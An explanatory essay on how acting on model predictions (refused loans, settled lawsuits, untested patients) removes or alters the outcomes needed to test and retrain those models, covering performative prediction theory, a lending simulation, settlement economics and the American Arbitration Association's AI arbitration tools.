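# When relying on a model's predictions stops the outcomes that would test it

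## How acting on a prediction can remove the outcome that would test it

A predictive model estimates an outcome that nobody knows yet, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or which side will win a lawsuit. Developers build the model from past cases with known outcomes and correct it as new outcomes come in. If people act on the predictions instead of waiting, some of those new outcomes never occur and others go unrecorded, which makes the model's errors harder to find.

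Suppose a model gives the plaintiff in a lawsuit a 70 percent chance of winning $100,000. Both sides believe the forecast and want to avoid a slow, expensive trial, so they settle for $70,000, and no court gives a verdict. One verdict would have been little evidence of whether 70 percent was right, but a few hundred verdicts in cases with the same forecast would have been a good test. If those cases settle too, the figure goes unchecked.

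One such service is a simulator launched in March 2026 by the American Arbitration Association (2026), a large private provider of dispute resolution. It gives one party to a construction dispute an AI-generated decision based on that party's documents. The decision is not binding, and the association lists settlement among the steps it may inform. The association, which shares the name AAA-ICDR with its international division, says the system behind the simulator learned from more than 1,500 past construction awards (AAA-ICDR, 2025). An award is an arbitrator's decision, the counterpart of a verdict. If a dispute settles after a simulation, the arbitrator doesn't issue one.

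It is unclear whether AI makes settlement more common overall. Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* reports attorneys' complaints that consulting AI gives clients unrealistic expectations and makes their cases harder to resolve. Outcomes were also missing before AI. *Conflict Analytics*, an article on data science in dispute resolution, notes that most disputes end in negotiation and so never enter the data, which can make predictions based only on court decisions inaccurate.

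### Ground truth, labels and deference

*Ground truth* is the outcome people check a prediction against, such as a verdict, a repayment, a test result or, in some settings, a careful human grade. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines it as "The thing that actually happened." In its example, a model predicts whether a first-year university student will graduate within six years, and the ground truth is whether the student did.

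A *label* is one recorded instance of ground truth, attached to one case. Usage varies, and the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, reproduced in AKIT's *ground truth* entry in an Estonian glossary, applies the term ground truth to the labelled value itself and adds that labelled data need not match the real values. Keeping the two terms separate is useful because a label can be wrong, as when an arrest record stands in for a crime, and an outcome can occur without anyone labelling it.

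In *training*, developers adjust a model until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. In *evaluation*, they compare its predictions with labels that they held back from training. A shortage of labels therefore lets the model fall out of date and leaves its owner with no good way to notice.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) distinguishes a model's prediction, the yes-or-no decision that a decision-maker bases on it, often by accepting everyone above a cutoff score, and the ground truth, which is unknown when the decision is made. *Deference* means acting on the prediction without waiting for, or seeking, the outcome it predicts. A bank defers when it refuses a loan because of a credit score, and a doctor defers when they skip a test because software puts the patient at low risk. Deference can be sensible in each case but still reduce the supply of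 labels, the recorded outcomes that would test the model's predictions.

### Unseen, prevented, discontinued and altered outcomes

Some outcomes happen but go *unseen*. An untested patient still either has the disease or does not. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes the usual situation in diagnosis, where a hospital has routine measurements for all its patients but a final diagnosis only for those who were tested. The missing label still corresponds to a fact about the patient, which a later test may recover.

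Other outcomes are *prevented*. When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant neither repays it nor defaults on it, so no record can show which would have happened. Similarly, settling a lawsuit prevents a verdict, and jailing a defendant before trial leaves them no chance to miss a court date. Analysts can estimate what would have happened, or a decision-maker can treat some similar cases differently and observe the outcomes.

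Unseen and prevented outcomes leave the same gap in a dataset. The term *selective labels* covers both and refers to labels that exist only for cases where a certain decision was made. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) named the problem, with bail as a leading example. D'Amour (2025) states in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data available for evaluating a new system come from the same decision process the system is supposed to improve.

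Outcomes can also be *discontinued* when the institution that produces them shrinks because fewer people use it. Courts and public forums produce outcomes when people bring them cases and questions. If enough people ask a chatbot instead of a forum, the volunteers who used to answer may leave, and a question that the chatbot handles badly would then get no answer at the forum either. This loss also affects people who never relied on a prediction, so it should be treated separately from a refused loan or a settled case.

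The most developed theory of such a decline, in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), concerns shared knowledge in general. In its model, a person who works at a decision learns about their own situation and also adds a little to what everyone knows. *AI and Collective Knowledge* (Stone Center, 2026), a plain-language summary, uses the example of an investor, who needs to understand stocks and bonds in general as well as their own tolerance for risk. When an AI system recommends an investment, the investor saves that effort but no longer adds to common knowledge. If people cut their effort sharply enough and the recommendations exceed a certain accuracy, general knowledge in the model eventually vanishes, even though the personal advice remains good.

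This result is theoretical. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), a critique, objects that the result depends on how strongly human effort responds to AI advice, which the original paper does not measure, and on an assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge itself. Both objections are sound, but the critique accepts the underlying diagnosis that people who save themselves effort leave everyone who would have used the by-product of that effort worse off.

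An *altered* outcome is still recorded, but acting on the prediction has changed it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of 84 works, gives two hospital examples with opposite effects on the model's apparent accuracy. A high predicted chance of death can lead clinicians to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the death that follows then counts as a correct prediction. A high predicted chance of readmission can lead to follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, so the model appears to have been wrong.

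Suppose a hospital flags 100 patients as high-risk. Without follow-up care, 40 of them would be readmitted, but the care prevents 25 of those readmissions, so the hospital records only 15. A developer who trains a new model on these records without accounting for the care will conclude that such patients are fairly safe. A hospital that relies on the new model might then stop the care that kept them from returning. The dataset has no missing entries that would point to the error. Deployment that changes the population or the outcomes a model predicts is called *performative prediction*.

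### A taxonomy of feedback loops

All four effects are related to what engineers call a feedback loop. In machine learning, by the definition that Google gives, a loop exists when the predictions of a model affect the data from which that model, or a different one, later learns. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort these loops by the part of the process on which the decision acts. They distinguish five:

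- Sampling loop: the decision changes who turns up. Speech recognition that works badly for non-native speakers drives them away, and later training data then contain even less of their speech.
- Individual loop: the decision changes the person. A news recommendation can shift the reader's opinions.
- Feature loop: the decision changes what the model's owner can measure about the person. A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score.
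- ML model loop: the decision determines whether a case enters the data for training or evaluation. An employer learns about the skills of the candidates it hires and of no others.
- Outcome loop: the decision changes the outcome before anyone observes it. A high interest rate makes default more likely.

Unseen and prevented outcomes both belong to the ML model loop, in which the decision affects which data are collected. The taxonomy doesn't distinguish between them, though the difference matters to anyone trying to recover the missing label. Altered outcomes belong to the outcome loop if someone uses the altered label in later training or evaluation. Discontinued outcomes fit the taxonomy less well. The closest match is the sampling loop, which also involves people leaving, but it concerns the mix of people who remain in the pool and doesn't cover a court or forum that produces fewer outcomes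 for everyone.

| Effect on the outcome | Example | What the data contain | Feedback loop | How to obtain a usable label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen | A patient at low predicted risk gets no test | The patient's features, no label | ML model | Test some of these patients anyway |
| Prevented | A bank refuses a loan | The applicant's features, no label | ML model | Grant some similar loans |
| Discontinued | A forum loses its users | Few new cases of any kind | Sampling, in part | Keep the institution in use, or pay for a substitute |
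| Altered | Follow-up care averts a readmission | A label that the decision helped to produce | Outcome | Withhold the prediction in some cases and compare |

One application can contain several loops at once. Pagan and colleagues find a possible role for all five in lending. They also caution against assuming that feedback always does harm, and their simulations of a recommendation platform with 1,000 users had mixed results. In one, users who did not receive a relevant recommendation left, newcomers tended to resemble those who stayed, and one group shrank from 504 members to 89 after 10,000 steps. In another, the platform began by underestimating one group's interests, but it kept receiving accurate information from its users and the bias faded to roughly zero. These results depend on rules that the researchers wrote into the simulations, so the sizes of the effects don't apply to real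 platforms, but the contrast suggests that bias can fade when informative data keeps arriving.

### A lender with 1,000 applicants

Selective labels can hide much of a model's performance, as an example with invented numbers shows. A lender scores 1,000 applicants, lends to the 300 with the best scores and refuses the other 700. Of the 300 borrowers, 270 repay and 30 default. If each acceptance counts as a prediction of repayment and each refusal as a prediction of default, the lender can report that its model was right for 90 percent of the people whose outcomes it saw.

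For the whole group of 1,000, the number of correct predictions is 270 plus however many of the 700 refused applicants would have defaulted. The total could be anywhere from 270 (27 percent), if all 700 would have repaid, to 970 (97 percent), if all would have defaulted. Neither extreme is likely, but the lender's 300 outcomes are compatible with both and with everything in between. Narrowing the range requires outcomes among people like the 700, or an assumption about them.

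More rounds of lending under the same policy do not help. After ten rounds, the lender has 3,000 outcomes and knows its accuracy among accepted applicants quite precisely, but its accuracy among all 10,000 applicants could still be anywhere in a range 70 percentage points wide.

The lender can count 30 loans that it should not have made, but it cannot count the good customers it lost by refusing them loans. A manager who responds only to the visible mistakes will raise the cutoff, and next year the lender will see outcomes for fewer people.

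The missing outcomes also make it hard to decide whether to replace the model. Suppose a rival model would also accept 300 applicants, including 200 whom the current model accepted and 100 whom it refused. The lender has outcomes for the 200 accepted by both models. But whether it should switch depends on how the 100 refused applicants compare with the 100 borrowers they would replace, and it has outcomes only for the borrowers.

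### When deference does no harm

In many settings, people can act on predictions without losing any labels. The clearest are those where outcomes can be observed whatever anyone decides. If a family cancels a picnic because rain is forecast, the weather station still records the day's rainfall. Fybish and Susnjak list weather prediction among the fields where feedback loops are less common. In Pagan and colleagues' terms, there is no ML model loop if each case and its outcome enter the data regardless of the decision.

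Whether a model's predictions can be tested depends on how people use them as well as on what the model predicts. If a university forecasts which students will graduate and only files the forecasts, it will eventually learn whether each student graduated. If it uses the forecasts to decide whom to admit, it won't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have graduated there. If it uses them to assign tutors, the tutoring alters the outcomes. Even when the university only files the forecasts, it must wait six years for the outcomes, and an error can persist for that long.

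Deferring to a model is also fairly safe where a machine can easily check the answer. A proof-checking program can verify a formal mathematical proof, and an automated test can run software, whether or not a person has already accepted the result. These checks protect only against the errors they test for, so software can pass every test and still do something its user did not want.

The remaining exception is a model that is accurate for every kind of case, used where the relation between features and outcomes stays fixed. The missing outcomes would then only have confirmed what the model's owner already believed. Both conditions are hard to meet. A model that was wrong about refused applicants on its first day will stay wrong about them, and no new outcomes will expose the error.

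Retraining can make a model worse even when the population doesn't respond to it. Valdrighi and colleagues prove this with a deliberately extreme construction, which can be illustrated with lending. Every applicant would repay, but nine in ten are of a type that the current model scores low, so the lender accepts only the remaining tenth. The model has one adjustable weight, which sets how differently it scores the two types and can range from zero to some maximum. If the lender had outcomes for everyone, the best weight would be zero, and it would accept all applicants. With outcomes only for accepted applicants, the best fit is the maximum weight, which is as far from the right answer as the model permits. The example shows that the error can be this large, but not how often real lenders come near it.

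## What repeated retraining does when the model decides which outcomes are seen

Models go out of date, so organizations usually fit a new one to recent data, deploy it, and do the same again some months later, which is called *repeated retraining*. Feedback loops can keep the sequence of models from ever settling, and if it does, the final model may not be a good one.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) sets out a mathematical framework for this problem, but it assumes that the developer sees the outcome of every case. Retraining can go much further wrong when the model also determines which outcomes the developer sees.

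### The distribution map

Let θ (theta) stand for a model's adjustable numbers. Standard machine learning theory assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution, meaning that each combination of features and outcome has a fixed frequency. Perdomo and colleagues replace this fixed distribution with D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying model θ. The *distribution map* is their name for the rule that assigns a distribution to each model. Suppose a bank charges higher interest rates to borrowers its model rates as risky, and those rates push some of them into default. D(θ) then contains more defaults among these borrowers than the distribution that would result from a model that rated them as safe.

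A loss function scores each prediction against the outcome, with lower scores for better predictions. A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = average of loss(case, θ) over cases drawn from D(θ)

Because θ appears twice, a developer can lower the risk in two ways. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, call them learning and steering. Learning means fitting the current data better, and steering means deploying a model that makes people's behaviour easier to predict.

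The framework has two standards for a good model:

- A *performatively stable* model is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining returns the same model.
- A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk of all the available models.

Stability and optimality don't imply each other, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. Stability is also much easier to check, because a developer can deploy the model, collect data, retrain it and see whether it changes. To confirm that a model is optimal, the developer would need to know how every other model would perform once deployed.

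### A coin whose bias depends on the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each coin has a mark X, either 1 or −1, and lands heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX. The model forecasts a probability of heads of ½ + θX. μ is the real difference between the two kinds of coin, and ε is how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

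If μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the best fit to the data produced under any θ is 0.2 + 0.2θ. A developer who starts at θ = 0 and keeps retraining gets 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, approaching the stable model at θ = 0.25. In general, the stable model is θ = μ/(1 − ε). Here it predicts a 75 percent chance of heads for coins marked 1, and 75 percent of those coins land heads.

The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), which is about 0.33. For the same coins, it predicts heads 83 percent of the time, but only 77 percent land heads. Its average squared error is still lower than that of the model with θ = 0.25 (0.183 against 0.188), because the exaggerated forecast makes the coins more lopsided and so easier to predict. Retraining on its data would lower θ to about 0.27, and further rounds would bring it back to 0.25.

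The two standards can also coincide. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which drivers avoid a route when the forecast trip is long, which shortens the trip. Suppose the trip takes 30 minutes in dry weather, rain would add 10, and each forecast minute above 30 removes a quarter of a minute of delay. A forecast of 38 minutes on rainy days then comes true, and the model that makes it is both stable and optimal.

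### When retraining converges

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues says that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if εβ/γ is less than 1. The three symbols have the following meanings:

- ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map. If two models differ by one unit, the data they produce differ by at most ε, measured by how far one would have to move the data points, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.
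- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how much the slope of the loss, as a function of θ, can change when a data point moves by one unit.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, or its minimum curvature in θ. When γ is large, a modest change in the data moves the best-fitting model only a little.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold.

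At a ratio of 1 or more, retraining can fail to settle. A simpler failure occurs when the outcome changes abruptly with the prediction. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. If a developer keeps retraining on the latest data, the model will alternate forever between predicting 0 and predicting 1, and no stable model exists.

Perdomo and colleagues also tested retraining in a simulation built on real credit records for 18,357 people. Simulated applicants followed a rule the researchers wrote, which let them adjust three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to improve their scores. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and failed to settle when they responded strongly.

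Under similar conditions, weak feedback also keeps stable and optimal models close together. In general, they need not be close. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites earlier work with extreme cases where the stable model has the highest possible performative risk.

### Results for strong feedback

The condition on εβ/γ excludes many practical uses, because decision-makers often apply a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo give the example of Wisconsin public schools, which offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. The actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff, so a tiny change in the model can sharply change some students' chances.

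Farina and Perdomo's own theorem needs no assumption about how people respond. It concerns online algorithms, which update the model after each new case. An algorithm's *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model chosen with hindsight. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average excess loss per round shrinks towards zero. Farina and Perdomo prove that if a developer runs an algorithm with sublinear regret and then picks at random among all the models it has produced, the resulting mixture is approximately stable. This means that, on average, switching to any single model would reduce the loss on the mixture's data by at most the regret divided by the number of rounds. Gradient descent, the standard method for training models in small steps, has sublinear regret if the loss is convex.

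In the alternating example, if the developer retrains on all past outcomes instead of only the latest, the predictions run 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖ and approach one half. The mixture of these models is approximately stable, as the theorem guarantees. But every outcome is still either 0 or 1, so the predictions remain wrong by about one half.

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) asks what retraining converges to when feedback is strong. He assumes that part of each outcome, the stable signal, does not depend on the model. On a video platform, the signal might be a video's quality, while the model increases viewing time for the videos it places prominently. If uncorrected, strong feedback makes the predictions grow without limit. Hardt shows that penalizing large predictions can prevent this, and that retraining then recovers the signal up to a scale factor.

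Suppose two videos would hold viewers for 1 and 2 minutes on quality alone, and each predicted minute adds 2 more minutes of viewing. With a penalty of 4 in Hardt's formula, the predictions settle at ⅓ and ⅔ of a minute, while viewers watch for 1⅔ and 3⅓ minutes. The model ranks the videos correctly but understates viewing time by a factor of five. A developer who knows the formula can calculate the strength of the feedback from three successive models and correct the scale. But if feedback is stronger for some videos than for others, the ranking can also be wrong.

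This result is encouraging for platforms that show every item to somebody. Hardt allows deployment to change how common each kind of case is, but assumes that it never removes a kind of case from the data. For a lender that trains on recorded repayments, this amounts to assuming *overlap*, meaning that every kind of case has some chance of having its outcome observed, but a lender with a fixed cutoff score violates this condition.

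Farina and Perdomo's theorem still applies to such a lender, because it allows any distribution map, including one that yields only accepted applicants. But it then guarantees only that no single model would have fitted those applicants much better. The model could fit everyone else badly.

### Retraining on accepted applicants alone

Valdrighi and colleagues add selective labels to the framework by having the lender accept only applicants whose score reaches a cutoff. They use the extreme example from the previous section, in which every applicant would repay, to prove that retraining on accepted cases can go as wrong as the model allows.

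In the proof, 90 percent of applicants have the feature x = −1 and 10 percent have x = 1. The model gives each applicant the score θx, where θ lies between 0 and some maximum B, and the lender accepts anyone with a score of at least 0. The predicted probability of repayment is the logistic function of the score, 1/(1 + e^(−θx)). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

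If the lender saw all the outcomes, the average loss would be

0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(−θ))

This rises steadily with θ, so the best choice is θ = 0. Everyone then scores 0, and the lender accepts them all. But if θ starts above 0, applicants with x = −1 have negative scores and the lender refuses them. The remaining data contain only people with x = 1, all of whom repay, and the average loss is log(1 + e^(−θ)). That loss falls steadily as θ rises, so retraining sets θ to B.

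| θ | Predicted repayment, x = 1 | Predicted repayment, x = −1 | Average loss, accepted applicants | Average loss, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.31 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 0.05 | 2.75 |

When retraining moves θ from 1 to 3 with B = 3, the loss the lender can measure falls from 0.31 to 0.05, while the loss over all applicants more than doubles. Every accepted applicant repays, so the lender never sees a mistake. It keeps refusing 90 percent of its applicants, all of whom would have repaid. As in the earlier lending example, more rounds of retraining don't help.

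The example depends on a very restricted model. Adding a second adjustable number, for the general level of repayment, would let the model predict that everyone repays. But the accepted cases would not lead the developer to that prediction, because they give information only about the sum of the two numbers, which sets the score for x = 1. The score for x = −1 depends on their difference.

### A worst-case correction

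Valdrighi and colleagues propose using the features of refused applicants even though their outcomes are missing. The lender sets a lower and an upper limit on each refused applicant's probability of repaying. If it knows nothing about that probability, the limits are 0 and 1. It then retrains the model with the ordinary loss for accepted applicants and a pessimistic loss for refused ones. The expected loss for a refused applicant is a weighted average of the loss if they repay and the loss if they default, so the worst case lies at one of the two limits. The method replaces that worst case with a smooth approximation slightly above it, to keep the curvature that the convergence theory needs.

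They prove a limit on the resulting error. Let κ be the largest gap, after one round from the same starting point, between the model the method gives and the model the lender would get with all the outcomes. In the long run, the distance from the true stable model is at most

κ / (1 − εβ/γ)

For a logistic model, κ is at most proportional to the average width of the limits, counting accepted applicants as zero. A lender that refuses 70 percent of applicants and knows nothing about them has an average width of 0.7. If it can narrow each refused applicant's range to 10 percentage points, the average falls to 0.07. Feedback magnifies the remaining error, doubling the bound when εβ/γ is 0.5 and multiplying it by ten when the ratio is 0.9. Under the theorem, the models stay within this distance but may keep moving inside it.

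Models that differ only slightly can still lead to very different decisions. In the 90 percent example with limits of 0 and 1, the method gives θ of about 0.11 instead of B. That is close to the right answer of 0, but applicants with x = −1 still get slightly negative scores, so the lender still refuses all of them. If the lender knew that at least 20 percent of these applicants would repay, the same calculation would give θ = 0 and the lender would accept everyone. In this case, even such weak outside knowledge helps more than any number of further rounds of retraining.

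To narrow the limits, the lender can compare refused applicants with similar people it has ever accepted. This requires a maximum rate, Lₓ, at which the probability of repayment can change as applicants' features change. If Lₓ is 0.15 and an accepted applicant has a 60 percent chance of repaying, a refused applicant whose features are one unit away must have a chance between 45 and 75 percent. The lender cannot determine Lₓ from accepted applicants alone, because the probability of repayment might change faster among those it refuses. It also needs expert judgement or outcomes from some applicants accepted at random.

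### The lending simulation

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method on simulated applicants, with credit scores and repayment rates taken from FICO data, which is used in American credit scoring. They ran 400 rounds with 100,000 applicants in each. After each deployment, credit scores rose for people more likely than not to repay and fell for the others, by an amount that depended on the model's prediction. The training objective also penalised differences in average score between Black and white applicants.

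The lower and upper limits on refused applicants' repayment quickly narrowed to about 10 percentage points apart and then to 8, ending at averages of roughly 16 and 24 percent. After 400 rounds, the model was 0.212 from the stable model that a lender with every outcome would have reached, closer than any other method tested. Retraining on accepted applicants alone ended further away, and adding accepted applicants from the previous two rounds made almost no difference. A *doubly robust estimator*, which gives more weight to the outcomes of people who were unlikely to be accepted, did not settle. It relies on overlap, meaning that every applicant has some chance of being accepted, and a fixed cutoff gives applicants below it no chance.

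In the main test, the method used the correct value of Lₓ, 0.15, which a real lender would not know. When the value was up to 50 percent too high or too low, the performative risk stayed at 0.336 and the distance ranged from 0.159 to 0.282. In a more realistic test, the researchers estimated Lₓ from 2,000 applicants accepted at random. The estimate was nearly twice the true value and the distance rose to 0.363, but the risk increased by only 0.001.

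These results are good evidence that the method works when its assumptions roughly hold, but the simulation was a fairly favourable setting. Most refused applicants were poor risks, unlike those in the 90 percent example. Credit scores also responded smoothly to the predicted probability, whereas a real borrower's score depends partly on whether they receive a loan. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that a response to yes-or-no decisions can break the sensitivity condition that the convergence theory requires.

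### Drift among refused applicants

The world can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Label drift* is a change over time in how often outcomes occur, such as a rise in the overall default rate during a recession. *Concept drift* is a change in how outcomes depend on a case's features. For example, a missed payment might go from being a strong sign of future default to a weak one. Perdomo and colleagues use "concept drift" more broadly, for any change in the distribution of cases over time.

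Developers normally detect both kinds of drift by comparing recent outcomes with older ones. They cannot do this for a group whose outcomes nobody sees. The lender in the earlier example, which accepts 300 of 1,000 applicants, could not use this comparison to detect that the share of refused applicants who would default had fallen from 25 percent to 8 percent.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted applicants who default | 30 of 300 | 30 of 300 |
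| Refused applicants who would default | 175 of 700 | 56 of 700 |
| Accuracy the lender can measure | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy over all applicants | 44.5% | 32.6% |

The default rate across all applicants has fallen from 20.5 to 8.6 percent, which is label drift. If the applicants' features have stayed the same, it is also concept drift. The people the lender refuses are now slightly less likely to default, on average, than the people it accepts. But the lender's records look the same in both periods, so no statistical test on them could distinguish the two periods. Valdrighi and colleagues note more generally that two patterns of repayment can agree for every accepted applicant and differ for the refused ones.

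The lender still sees the features of everyone who applies, so it would notice if refused applicants began to report higher incomes. But to conclude that fewer of them would default, it would have to assume that income still predicts repayment as it did before, and concept drift would make that assumption false.

### A stable model can be wrong

A model can stay nearly the same through yearly retraining without being sound. After the fall in defaults described above, the lender's new training data match the old, so retraining returns the same model and the lender keeps the same cutoff. In the 90 percent example, retraining on accepted applicants can leave either of two models unchanged. It leaves θ at 0 if θ starts there, and at B once θ has reached B. One model leads the lender to accept everyone and the other to refuse nine in ten, and the starting point determines which one the lender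 ends up with.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces give no reason to change it. That holds even when the developer sees every outcome, because a better model might produce different data. With selective labels, the developer can also miss errors in the data that already exist. A small number of outcomes from outside the accepted group could expose these errors. If the lender granted loans to 100 randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse, it could expect about 25 defaults before the change and about 8 after it.

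## Courts: when a forecast leads the parties to settle

A lender alone decides which applicants' outcomes it will see, whereas either party to a civil lawsuit can refuse to settle. AI could make settlement easier, because a forecast of the verdict can bring the parties' expectations closer together. It could also make settlement harder by reducing the cost of legal work, which makes a trial less expensive to risk.

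### The settlement inequality

Gans (2024), in *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations*, starts from the standard economic model, in which a plaintiff and a defendant bargain over a payment before trial. The model has five quantities:

- J is the sum that the defendant must pay if the plaintiff wins at trial.
- pP is the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff will win.
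- pD is the defendant's estimate of that same chance.
- cP and cD are what the plaintiff and the defendant would each spend on a trial.

A plaintiff who goes to trial expects to end up with pPJ − cP, and will not settle for less. A defendant expects to lose pDJ + cD, and will not pay more. They can settle if the plaintiff's minimum is no higher than the defendant's maximum, which means that

(pP − pD)J ≤ cP + cD

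The left side is the parties' disagreement about what the case is worth. The right side is the total they would save by avoiding a trial. If they agree on the odds, they always settle in this model, because a trial only costs them money. Verdicts are therefore selective labels, which exist only for disputes where the inequality fails.

Suppose a builder sues a client for $1 million. The builder puts the chance of winning at 0.7, the client puts it at 0.4, and a trial would cost each of them $100,000. The builder wants at least $600,000 and the client will pay at most $500,000, so they go to trial. If both see a forecast they trust and their estimates move to 0.6 and 0.5, the builder's minimum falls to $500,000 and the client's maximum rises to $600,000. Gans assumes the parties split the gain from settling equally, which gives a payment of $550,000. If AI then cuts the cost of a trial to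 $40,000 each, the builder's minimum is $560,000 and the client's maximum is $540,000, so they go to trial.

| Stage | Beliefs | Trial cost, each side | Disagreement, (pP − pD)J | Combined costs, cP + cD | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.7 and 0.4 | $100,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | Trial |
| Shared forecast | 0.6 and 0.5 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | Settlement |
| Shared forecast and cheaper litigation | 0.6 and 0.5 | $40,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 | Trial |

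Dividing the combined costs by J gives the widest disagreement at which the parties can still settle. In the example, the fall in costs reduces this limit from 20 percentage points to 8. As litigation becomes cheaper, a forecast has to bring the parties' beliefs closer together to prevent a trial.

The outcome also depends on whose costs fall. If only the builder's costs fell to $40,000, combined costs would be $140,000 and the parties would still settle. But the payment would rise from $550,000 to $580,000, because a cheaper trial would let the builder hold out for more.

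These calculations use the American rule, under which each side pays its own costs. Under the English rule the loser pays for both sides, and optimistic parties each expect the other to pay. The right side of the inequality then shrinks to (1 − (pP − pD))(cP + cD), or $180,000 in the second row of the table. Gans prints the multiplier as 1 − pP − pD, apparently a sign error, but also concludes that the English rule makes settlement less likely.

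### Who buys a forecast and who discloses it

Gans then adds a seller who offers a forecast for a fee. He assumes that the forecast reveals with certainty who would win, that the buyer can prove to the other side what the forecast was, and that each party knows whether the other has bought one.

Under these assumptions, one party's purchase of a forecast informs both parties, and the case does not go to trial. A plaintiff with a favourable forecast discloses it and settles for roughly the full judgment. A plaintiff with an unfavourable forecast keeps quiet, but the defendant can guess why and refuses to pay, so the plaintiff drops the case. A defendant likewise discloses only a favourable forecast, and the plaintiff can infer an unfavourable one from silence.

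In the first row of the table, each party would pay up to $100,000 for such a forecast, which is the whole cost of its trial. The builder still puts its chance of winning at 0.7, so it expects to receive $700,000 with a forecast, compared with $600,000 from a trial after costs. The client expects to pay $400,000 with a forecast instead of $500,000 with a trial. Each thinks the forecast will probably prove it right, so they don't settle before buying one.

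Each party would also prefer the other to pay the fee, since both receive the information. Gans avoids this problem by assuming that one party would pay more than twice as much as the other, so the seller sets a price that only that party will accept. This assumption is demanding, since with beliefs of 0.7 and 0.4, the plaintiff's trial costs must be more than five times the defendant's, or the defendant's more than eleven times the plaintiff's. Gans leaves the case of equal costs to future research.

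Parties who already agree on the odds may settle merely because a forecast is for sale. Suppose both give the plaintiff a 0.6 chance of winning $1 million, and a trial would cost the plaintiff $50,000 and the defendant $150,000. Without a forecast, they settle for $650,000, the expected judgment plus half the difference in costs. If the defendant bought a perfect forecast, the parties would settle for $1,050,000 with probability 0.6, and otherwise the defendant would pay nothing. The defendant would pay $630,000 on average, so the forecast is worth $20,000 to the defendant.

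If the fee is $10,000, however, the parties can save it by settling at once. They split the saving and agree on $635,000. The availability of the forecast has reduced the payment by $15,000, even though nobody has bought it. Gans concludes that a seller in this situation could not survive by charging per case and would sell subscriptions instead, as legal technology firms do.

He argues that his main results would hold with an imperfect forecast, although parties would pay less for it and might no longer share the same beliefs. Assuming a perfect forecast matters more for how many verdicts are available to test the forecast, because a real forecast, unlike a perfect one, has to be checked against verdicts.

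### The AI Arbitrator and the Resolution Simulator

The American Arbitration Association now offers one tool that drafts arbitrators' awards and another that simulates them. The first, the AI Arbitrator, opened in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The association trained it on the more than 1,500 construction awards mentioned earlier and refined it with expert-labelled examples. *AI arbitrators have now arrived at least in some cases* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes it as the first AI tool that a major arbitration body has deployed to generate awards.

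Both parties must opt in. They upload their arguments and evidence and check the software's summaries. The software then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises and issues. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties do not see the software's analysis or its draft.

The American Arbitration Association extended the tool to commercial disputes in 2026. Its *Release Notes* from July 2026 restrict the tool to claims for money and exclude binding arbitration in California. The law firm Dechert reports that the association considers the tool unsuitable for disputes with live witnesses or complex facts.

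The American Arbitration Association counts 580,000 cases filed in 2025 across all its services but gives no figure for the AI Arbitrator, so the tool's usage is hard to judge. The association claims that the tool cuts costs by 35 to 45 percent and reaches a resolution 20 to 25 percent faster. It published these figures about its own product without the number of cases or the method of comparison, so they are weak evidence of how much costs have fallen.

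A case that runs its full course under the AI Arbitrator still ends in an award. But a human arbitrator works from the software's draft, so the award partly reflects that draft. If the association later tests the software against these awards, it will count any mistaken draft that an arbitrator let stand as correct, and so overstate the software's accuracy. Asking some arbitrators to decide before they see the draft would make the test more reliable.

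The Resolution Simulator is closer to the forecast in Gans's model. The American Arbitration Association announced the simulator's launch in March 2026, though its *Resolution Simulator* page gives August as the start date for commercial and construction disputes. One party uploads the materials for both sides and corrects the software's list of issues. The software then produces a simulated decision with citations to the documents, without involving a human arbitrator.

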